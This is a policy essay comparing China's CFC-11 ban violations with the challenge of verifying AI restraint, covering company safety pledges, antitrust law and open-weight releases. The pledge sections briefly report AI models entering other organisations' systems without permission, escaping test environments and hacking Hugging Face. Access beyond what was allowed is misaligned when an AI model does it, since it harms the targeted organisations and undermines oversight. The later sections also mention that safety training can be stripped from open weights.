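Local officials in China have failed before to enforce a national promise. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, China agreed to stop making the gas CFC-11 by 2010. Within a few years of the deadline, hidden factories were making thousands of tonnes of it a year. Scientists outside China found the gas in air samples, Beijing cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to their earlier level. Other governments could measure this violation from abroad, which they can rarely do when checking whether another country's firms are keeping a promise.

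### The gas and the ban

CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, was once common in refrigerators and in the rigid polyurethane foam that insulates buildings and appliances. Foam makers mix two liquids with a blowing agent such as CFC-11, which makes the mixture expand. The gas then leaks out of the foam over decades. In the stratosphere it releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people and crops from ultraviolet light.

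The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries until 2010 to stop producing CFCs, about 15 years longer than industrialised countries. Industrialised countries also pay into a fund that helps developing countries switch. China joined in 1991 and has received more from the fund than any other country. It announced that it had ended CFC production in July 2007, two and a half years early, according to Feng's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*.

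Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, describes how the environment ministry controls these chemicals by giving production quotas to about 50 licensed companies and inspecting them often. Foam makers are far more numerous and mostly small, so monitoring them as closely would cost too much. The town of Xingfu in Shandong province alone has about 1,700 businesses that make cooking and refrigeration equipment.

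### What the air samples showed

Without any emissions, the atmosphere's concentration of CFC-11 would fall by about 1.7 percent a year, because sunlight in the stratosphere destroys the gas. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by about 0.85 percent a year because old foam and equipment kept leaking. Scientists expected the decline to speed up as the old stock ran down, but in 2014 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), noticed that it was slowing. Scientific American's *Mystery Solved* recounts that he and others took three years to narrow down the cause.

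Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated that annual global emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Countries were reporting almost no production at the time. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a northern source. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had also begun to rise and fall each autumn with those of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

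Changes in the winds could have produced part of this pattern. Montzka and colleagues simulated the winds and found that their estimate of the rise might be up to 50 percent too high. But no simulation with constant emissions reproduced the growing difference between the hemispheres. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier. A United Nations panel compared the extra emissions to scrapping 13 million large refrigerators every year.

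In May 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol traced much of the rise to eastern China, using frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind often brings polluted air from the mainland. Four research groups used wind models to work out which pattern of emissions best explained the readings. Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reports that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. This increase explained 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and most of it came from Shandong and Hebei provinces.

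Nobody has located the source of the rest of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. The monitoring stations could detect emissions from eastern China, the Korean peninsula, western Japan and parts of North America, Europe and Australia, but not from most of the world. Other countries may therefore have broken the ban too without anyone noticing.

### Why foam makers went back to CFC-11

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, began looking for the source as soon as the 2018 paper appeared. Its investigators contacted 25 Chinese foam makers and suppliers through online trading sites. Of the 21 that replied, 18 said they used CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded that this was common practice across the industry. EIA estimated China's emissions at 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year, but it relied on what these companies said about their industry, and companies that break the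 law have a reason to say that everyone does. The interviews are better evidence of why companies used the gas than of how much they used. EIA later tested foam samples from three of the companies and found CFC-11 in all of them.

The companies told EIA that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, and made better foam. One put the saving at 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*. The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* quotes a refrigerator maker in Xingfu as saying, "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent." Beijing had unintentionally made CFC-11 more attractive by tightening insulation standards, which raised demand for foam, while cutting the supply of HCFC-141b, which also harms the ozone layer.

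The penalties were too small to outweigh the savings from using CFC-11. Regulators fined six firms a total of 1.4 million yuan in 2018, an average of about 233,000 yuan each. A foam maker that used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 a year saved 100,000 yuan annually. Leaving aside the value of confiscated goods, a fine of average size would have deterred it only if it expected to be fined in more than about 43 percent of years.

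Most firms probably thought the risk was much lower. The plants that made the gas were simple and cheap, often had no name or registration, and moved when they attracted attention. One foam company kept a stock of the legal chemical "just for show" during inspections. Another said local environmental officials phoned before a municipal inspection and told it to shut down for the day. A manager at a legitimate chemical company told The New York Times that local governments ignored violations because there was money to be made.

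Provincial officials knew about the problem well before the foreign scientists published. By 2015, over about two years, Shandong had closed 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar gas, though courts had convicted only two people. One plant, closed in 2012, had made 1,100 tonnes of CFC-11 in 11 months and dumped waste that killed fish at nearby farms. In 2016 a Shandong environment office described illegal production as "quite vigorous".

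There is no sign that Beijing wanted the illegal production. In January 2018, four months before the first paper came out, it tightened controls on carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. The case therefore looks like involuntary defection, but Beijing could have done more to prevent it. Yang points out that regulators had not expected the gas to return, so they lacked the procedures, equipment and penalties to deal with it. China kept reporting to the United Nations that it had stopped production while one of its provinces was closing illegal plants.

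### Denials and inspections

China first responded publicly at a treaty meeting in Vienna in July 2018, where its delegation condemned EIA's report as "baseless accusations" from unreliable sources but praised the scientists' work. The delegation said officials had followed up on all 19 companies EIA had named to them, and that they had found no sign of CFC-11 at nine, were still investigating nine more, and were waiting for test results on the last.

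Other governments pressed China for answers. Japan said it might be hard to keep paying into the treaty's fund at the same level if countries that received the money were still producing CFCs. By the next meeting, in November, China was admitting that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

When the 2019 study named Shandong and Hebei, however, the environment ministry again said it had found no large-scale illegal use. The industry association had calculated that sales of legal blowing agents matched the country's foam output, leaving little room for CFC-11 (Hou 2019, *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*). Hu Jianxin, a Peking University professor who advises policymakers, similarly objected that, assuming a tenth of the gas escapes, 7,000 tonnes of emissions would mean about 70,000 tonnes of use, more than China's whole annual quota of HCFC-141b.

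Hu's figure depends on how much of the gas escapes early on, and he probably assumed too little. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimate that foam makers lose 17 to 50 percent of the gas while blowing the foam, and suggest that illegal production was perhaps two to four times the extra emissions. For eastern China, that would be 14,000 to 28,000 tonnes a year. That is still a large amount for an industry association to miss, but one or two dozen plants as productive as the one Shandong closed in 2012 could have made it.

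Beijing disputed the figures but also acted on them. China's own account, in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), describes two rounds of inspections. From August to October 2018, officials visited 1,172 companies nationwide, tested products from 394 with portable detectors, and fined six. In summer 2019, they visited 656 companies in 11 provinces and cities, tested products from 322, and sent samples from 37 to laboratories for a second test.

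They also destroyed three hidden plants. One, in Liaoning province, stood behind a seafood workshop and held 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. The other two, in idle factory buildings in Henan, together held 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11. By October 2019 police had arrested two suspects and released five on bail. Another had surrendered, and police were looking for three more.

Controlling carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, was probably the most useful step. Only 16 companies in China produced it, as a by-product of other chemicals. From June 2019 the ministry kept inspectors at all of them in two-week shifts, and it ordered meters that would report their output continuously. Ten chemical producers set up a hotline and offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal activity. The maximum reward was more than twice the average fine.

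### The decline in emissions

Two papers published together in February 2021 showed that CFC-11 emissions had dropped sharply. One covered global emissions. The other, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021), again used measurements from the Korean and Japanese stations. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives the combined results.

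| Period | Global emissions of CFC-11 (thousand tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (global figure covers 2014–2017 or 2014–2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the global fall in CFC-11 emissions, give or take 30 points. The fall was complete before the end of 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain it. Global emissions may still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes higher than they would have been without illegal production. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how fast old foam leaks CFC-11.

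Montzka and colleagues think stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the decline. The 43 tonnes that Chinese inspectors seized is well under 1 percent of one year's extra emissions, but a raid finds only what a plant has in stock, and other producers may have stopped out of fear. But the timing suggests that foreign exposure was only part of the reason. Park and colleagues found that emissions of carbon tetrachloride and of CFC-12, which factories usually make along with CFC-11, began falling one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Production was therefore probably declining in 2017 and 2018, partly before the first paper appeared. The refrigerator maker in Xingfu also said that officials first warned him about the gas in 2017.

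Most of the illegal gas has yet to escape. Park and colleagues estimate that the stock of CFC-11 in eastern China, mainly in foam, was up to 112,000 tonnes larger in 2019 than before 2013. NOAA gives a central estimate of 75,000 tonnes and a lower bound of 46,000. Worldwide, the increase could be between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes. This gas will leak from buildings and appliances for decades, and enforcement against producers cannot prevent that. The damage to the ozone layer should still be small, provided production has stayed down.

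### Whether enforcement lasted

The measurements in the two 2021 papers end in early 2020. Later evidence on other gases is less encouraging. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 air samples from two sites in eastern China and found that the region was still emitting 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. A good deal of this raw material for CFC-11 was therefore escaping after Beijing had put meters on its producers. The finding does not show that anyone was making CFC-11 again, because factories may lawfully use carbon tetrachloride to make other chemicals, and the study identifies machinery and chemical manufacturing as possible sources.

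HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of the refrigerant HCFC-22, may be a harder test of Chinese enforcement. China has banned factories from releasing it since 15 September 2021, according to the environmental policy group IGSD (2024). Yang reports that scientists have nevertheless found unexpected HFC-23 emissions since 2022, and that China is again a main suspect. In 2024 the United States and China proposed rival drafts of a decision on the problem before the treaty's members agreed on one. Yang does not say that anyone has proved a breach. If Chinese factories are responsible, that would be more worrying than the CFC-11 case, because HCFC-22 comes from licensed chemical companies that the ministry already inspects.

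Beijing has kept tightening its rules. In 2024 it amended its main regulation on these chemicals to raise penalties substantially, a change it had promised for 2020. IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* describes newer requirements to repair HFC-23 leaks and to report production and sales every quarter. China planned to start monitoring the air for banned gases in 2022, but in 2024 Yang still described the national network as something China needed to build.

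In September 2026 a vice minister said that China had phased out about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, more than half the total for all developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). The total may well be right, but official production figures were also close to zero while the hidden plants were running, so we cannot tell from such figures whether enforcement has lasted.

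### The comparison with AI

China's leading AI labs are more like its 50 licensed chemical producers than its foam makers. The government knows who they are, and a lab can't move thousands of chips to another village when it hears that inspectors are coming. The producers that broke the CFC-11 ban were not on the government's list. Their equivalent in AI would be a small developer with smuggled or rented chips. Beijing's best response to the hidden plants was to monitor the 16 companies that supplied their raw material. An AI agreement could monitor chip suppliers and large data centres in the same way, although smuggling would make this less effective.

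The greater difficulty is that air sampling cannot detect a training run. Ray Weiss, a geochemist who helps run one of the monitoring networks, compared the search for CFC-11 to monitoring for secret nuclear tests, which uses about 80 observation stations and 300 seismographs. Both methods depend on gas or vibrations that cross borders. EIA's approach would also be hard to copy, because foam suppliers talked to its investigators in the hope of making a sale, and a lab in the middle of a secret training run has nothing to sell yet.

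A foreign government would have to rely more on informers, intelligence or inspections inside China. Beijing could dismiss informers and intelligence more easily than published measurements, as it did at Vienna when it accepted the scientists' paper and rejected the undercover report.

Detection was also slow. Emissions rose from about 2013, the first paper appeared in 2018, and the study that identified the provinces followed a year later. The delay was tolerable because the ban is an aggregate limit, and the illegal gas should never add more than 2.5 percent to the chlorine in the atmosphere. A weakest-link limit on AI could not work if breaches went undetected for five years. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about 240-fold in that time.

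Beijing also gave up very little when it cracked down. The hidden plants were small, foam makers had a legal substitute, and a treaty that China valued was at stake. Even so, local officials had protected the plants. They would have more reason to protect an AI company that their own city had helped fund, and Beijing itself might hesitate to stop a lab it considered important to national power. But Beijing would know which company to contact. If outsiders could prove that a large Chinese lab was breaking a limit, Beijing could probably stop it faster than it stopped the foam makers, if it wanted to.

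Such proof would require a monitoring system already working before the first breach. Scientists caught the CFC-11 producers with networks that had been measuring the gas since the 1970s, long before the ban. The treaty's members have been slow to extend these networks. In 2024, six years after the first paper, they approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations.

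## Company safety pledges in place of state promises

If governments cannot be sure that their firms will show restraint, the firms might promise it themselves. AI companies in both countries have signed public safety pledges, some with the same wording, without waiting for legislation. The pledges are voluntary, although California has begun to require companies to keep some of them.

### The White House accord

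On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the leaders of the main American AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

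Under the accord, a company that trains or deploys frontier models should have four layers of checks. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord covers access to computer systems because Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments.

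Listed American companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. Unlike the accord, however, their system carries legal penalties. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and a public board inspects the accounting firms.

Accountants also have detailed rules about what correct accounts look like, but AI auditors do not yet have an equivalent. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

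Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump did say the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors, but Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against a company for misleading consumers about its own practices.

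Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows how audits of listed companies work. The Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic, would presumably still decide on export controls.

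Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though other questions remain open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For an international promise, Wheeler's objection is the more serious point, because a foreign government would have no fixed standard for judging the companies.

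Even a company that complied fully with all four layers would not have to hold back a model. If an auditor finds that a control has failed, the board committee must make sure the company repairs it, but training can continue in the meantime. The auditors report to the board, not the government. Officials probably learn more from the voluntary testing agreements described in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can examine models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

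### The 2024 pledges in Seoul and Beijing

Five of the accord's six signatories had already made a stronger promise in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments presented these commitments at an AI summit in Seoul, and Nvidia joined them later. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not … develop or deploy" the model at all. This commits companies to restraint, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

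Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. The organisers had also approached others, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised the pledge, and a think tank under the same ministry announced it.

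| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training; red-teaming | Red-teaming to identify severe threats | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment |
| Red lines | Each company sets its own thresholds | Not a focus of the text | None among the four layers |
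| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent of Seoul's stopping rule | Fix the problems that the checks find |
| Oversight | Internal governance; explain what part outsiders play, if any | Internal structures for safety and security | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| Disclosure | To the public, with exceptions for sensitive details | Capabilities and limitations of models | Reports to the board committee |
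| Other subjects | Research on using AI for global challenges | The same, with fuller terms on data, infrastructure and open-source safety | Regular meetings on standards |

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Some of the Chinese wording is identical to Seoul's, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired it. He suggests that Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its campaign against the technology companies, and may have seen red lines as too restrictive. The alliance presented a revised framework at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It added commitments on frontier risks and international cooperation, which brought its subject matter closer to Seoul's.

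The two pledges also relate to the state differently. The alliance's working groups produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020. Singer says these became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese pledge may therefore be an early draft of regulation, and a company that signs is cooperating with a ministry that may later help to regulate it. The pledge gives a foreign government some evidence of what Beijing wants, but weaker evidence of what Beijing will enforce, because the industry ministry also has to make the industry grow, as MITI did in Japan.

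### How well companies have kept their pledges

The most careful scoring covers an earlier American pledge, in which companies made eight AI safety promises to the Biden White House from July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric and scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

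A company can keep its promise and still score low, because the scorers give credit only for what outsiders can see, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. But another government would have the same limited view, and could not count a promise as kept just because the company said so.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. By the end of 2025 twenty companies had signed, and METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted published policies from twelve. None of the twelve was Chinese, although Zhipu had signed and MiniMax and 01.AI had joined later. Some of the twelve were late. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Publishing a document is far easier for a company than giving up a model, so a 60 percent publication rate is a poor sign for harder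 promises.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and the only consequence was bad publicity.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, had outside experts grade eight American and Chinese companies for its December 2025 index. The experts judged them on the same 35 indicators, using published material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba a D−. The weaker American companies did about as well as the Chinese ones, so a developer's home country seems to be a poor guide to its safety practices.

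The index covers general safety practice, not compliance with any single pledge. It also rewards publication, so it may undervalue what Chinese companies report privately, such as the test results they file with the Cyberspace Administration. But public evidence from China has sometimes come too late to be useful. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights, when it could no longer recall the model.

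### How companies change their own rules

A company can also avoid breaking a pledge by rewriting it. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic now promises regular public reports on risk, and says it will delay development if it both leads the AI race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

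The new condition is much narrower. A company in second place would have no duty to delay, however dangerous its model was, and in a close race every company can believe it is second. Anthropic's executives also judge whether both conditions hold. The revision may still have been honest, since openly dropping a promise the company does not expect to keep misleads people less than leaving it on the company's website.

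Other labs had written similar exits into their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's older policy also had an exit for cases where a competitor's conduct already posed a serious risk to the world.

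Each of these clauses is reasonable for one company, because a lab that holds back alone may lose its business without making anyone safer. But the clauses are worrying in combination, because if one developer outside the pledge releases a dangerous model, the first signatory may relax its rules in response, which gives the next signatory a reason to do the same. A pledge with such clauses unintentionally has the same defect as a weakest-link limit.

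California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework may therefore break the law and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fine is a weak deterrent because delaying a frontier model would cost far more. The company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

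Private lawsuits could cost more. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over its AI's hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Duball also notes that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Courts in such cases compensate people for past harm or for misleading statements. They are unlikely to order a lab to stop training because it once said it would.

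### The calls to slow down together

Several lab leaders said in 2026 that they would like AI to develop more slowly. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the forum that he would also prefer a slower pace, but that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology. He added that if the United States did not sell chips to China, the pace would be for him and Hassabis to work out, and he was confident they could.

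According to Duball, developers' calls to pace frontier development had helped make safety concerns acute by September, and Amodei was the most vocal of these developers. Yet after the White House meeting, he said that the companies needed to work together to win the AI race and "win safely". The accord he signed that day does not address the pace of development.

None of these leaders has offered to stop for long while the others continue, because a lab that pauses loses out if any rival carries on. Suppose the lab loses *c* in that case and gains *b* if all its rivals pause too. If *p* is the probability that every rival keeps to the pause, joining makes sense only when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, so *p* must be more than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the loss would be four times the gain, *p* must be above 0.8. With five rivals who decide independently, each would have to be about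 96 percent likely to comply. With ten, to allow for Chinese developers, the figure rises to about 98 percent.

The calculation leaves out what a lab could gain by secretly continuing while the others stopped, so the trust needed is probably greater. Competitors have no right to inspect one another's data centres, and a lab cannot reach 96 percent confidence from a rival's public statements. A government can send inspectors and impose penalties, which is largely why a pause among companies would need governments.

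In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides which projects are safety-conscious and how close they are, so no other lab could count on its help.

### Antitrust law

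At the White House, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that the developers were "moving together as one", according to Duball. That is an awkward thing for competitors to say in the United States, where courts applying the Sherman Act of 1890 usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal, regardless of any benefits. Japan's carmakers faced the same legal risk in 1981, and their government removed it by ordering the export limit.

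Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. AI labs would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than a remedy, but they too would be agreeing to release it later than they would under competition.

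The President's approval would not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to keep petrol prices up and had accepted it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

These rulings matter for the accord because the six companies will meet regularly under it to set standards and best practices. Common standards for testing are probably lawful, since courts generally let competitors write safety standards through a fair procedure. It would be much riskier for the companies to agree at one of those meetings to postpone the next generation of models. The Justice Department could promise not to sue, but customers could still claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general could also sue.

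The labs may lawfully lobby together for a legal limit, even one that would reduce competition, because the First Amendment protects joint appeals to the government. They could also ask the President to supervise an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would give them a defence against antitrust claims. Any lab may also stop on its own, so antitrust law helps explain why the labs have not signed a joint pause, but not why each of them carries on.

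Chinese companies face less antitrust risk at home. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also forbids competitors to restrict output or the development of new technology, but it allows exceptions in the public interest, and regulators are unlikely to punish a pledge that a ministry organised. Chinese companies can still be sued in American courts. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, and China's commerce ministry told the court that it had required them to do so. The companies lost at trial and faced damages of about $147 million. An appeals court finally dismissed the case in 2021 because it accepted that Chinese law had compelled the companies to fix prices. If Chinese and American labs agreed to slow down together, a state order would protect the Chinese labs from such suits better than a voluntary pledge would.

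### What pledges add to a government's promise

Pledges are much quicker than laws. The six companies are due to hire their auditors within 93 days of signing the accord, a deadline the White House announced in December. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Congress took about 18 months to pass the implementing act. The companies also know their models better than any legislator does, and the accord addresses incidents they had disclosed only weeks earlier.

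A pledge can also give rival countries a common text before their governments have agreed on anything. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris, and that companies on both sides could provide "temporary scaffolding" until governments agreed on something permanent. Chinese companies did not sign in large numbers. But American and Chinese negotiators defining a safety test could still save some time by starting with wording that companies in both countries have accepted.

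A bigger difficulty is that a pledge covers only the developers that sign it, and a company's next chief executive can withdraw it. A pledge might in theory outlast a president, since the companies that made the 2023 promises said they would keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Agreements with the government have proved less stable. Axios reported that the testing agreements Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2024 "have been renegotiated" to reflect the Trump administration's directives.

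A company's pledge also places no duty on its government. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. A president who publicly promised other countries to limit AI might bind the United States in the same way, but a company's chief executive could not. If Anthropic or OpenAI abandoned a pledge, China would have no claim against the United States. The government could also still ask a company to do the opposite of what it pledged, as the Pentagon did when it punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use.

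Pledges could become more useful if Congress turned them into law, and the accord's signatories accept that codifying its measures may eventually make sense. OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework in June, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would provide for federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI. That would reach further than the June order against Anthropic, which did not restrict training.

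Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that consensus was "elusive" and that technical progress had made the House's earlier AI recommendations obsolete. An American negotiator who offered China a limit on training could therefore cite the audits that six companies have agreed to commission, but no federal law that would make any of them stop training.

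## Developers that a national promise might not cover

A government that promised restraint would probably think first of its few largest labs. An agreement designed for them could miss other developers, such as publishers of open-weight models, university labs and startups. These groups overlap. Moonshot, for example, is a Beijing startup that publishes its weights, and university researchers often build on models that companies like it publish.

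### Why publication is irreversible

When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company could switch them off within hours because they ran on servers it controlled. If it had published the weights, the order would have come too late. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer that publishes weights can never again monitor or ban users or withdraw the model. People who have the weights can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

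Copies of a model are easy to keep. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from summer 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes more equipment, but two standard servers, each with eight Nvidia H200s, together have about 2.3 terabytes of chip memory, enough to hold it. Those two servers would fall just outside the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which covers only clusters larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent.

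A state can therefore stop a company from releasing a new model, but once a model has been released, the state can only make copies harder to use. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) suggests requiring cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models have passed American safety tests before hosting them. This would affect most businesses, but not someone who already had a copy. It could also be expensive, since Chinese open models reportedly account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

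Open weights also benefit companies, which can run a model privately and adapt it, and some safety research, which needs access to the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI broke into its systems. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals. His organisation found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

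A sensible policy would probably allow most open-model releases and test the most capable models before publication. But the White House's voluntary testing framework has reportedly left out open models so far. Open models seem to need testing more than closed ones, because mistakes with them are much harder to correct.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, on 23 October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during the later stages of training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Before the open release, it removed the security-related data from both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

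Moonshot then measured the effect with a test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

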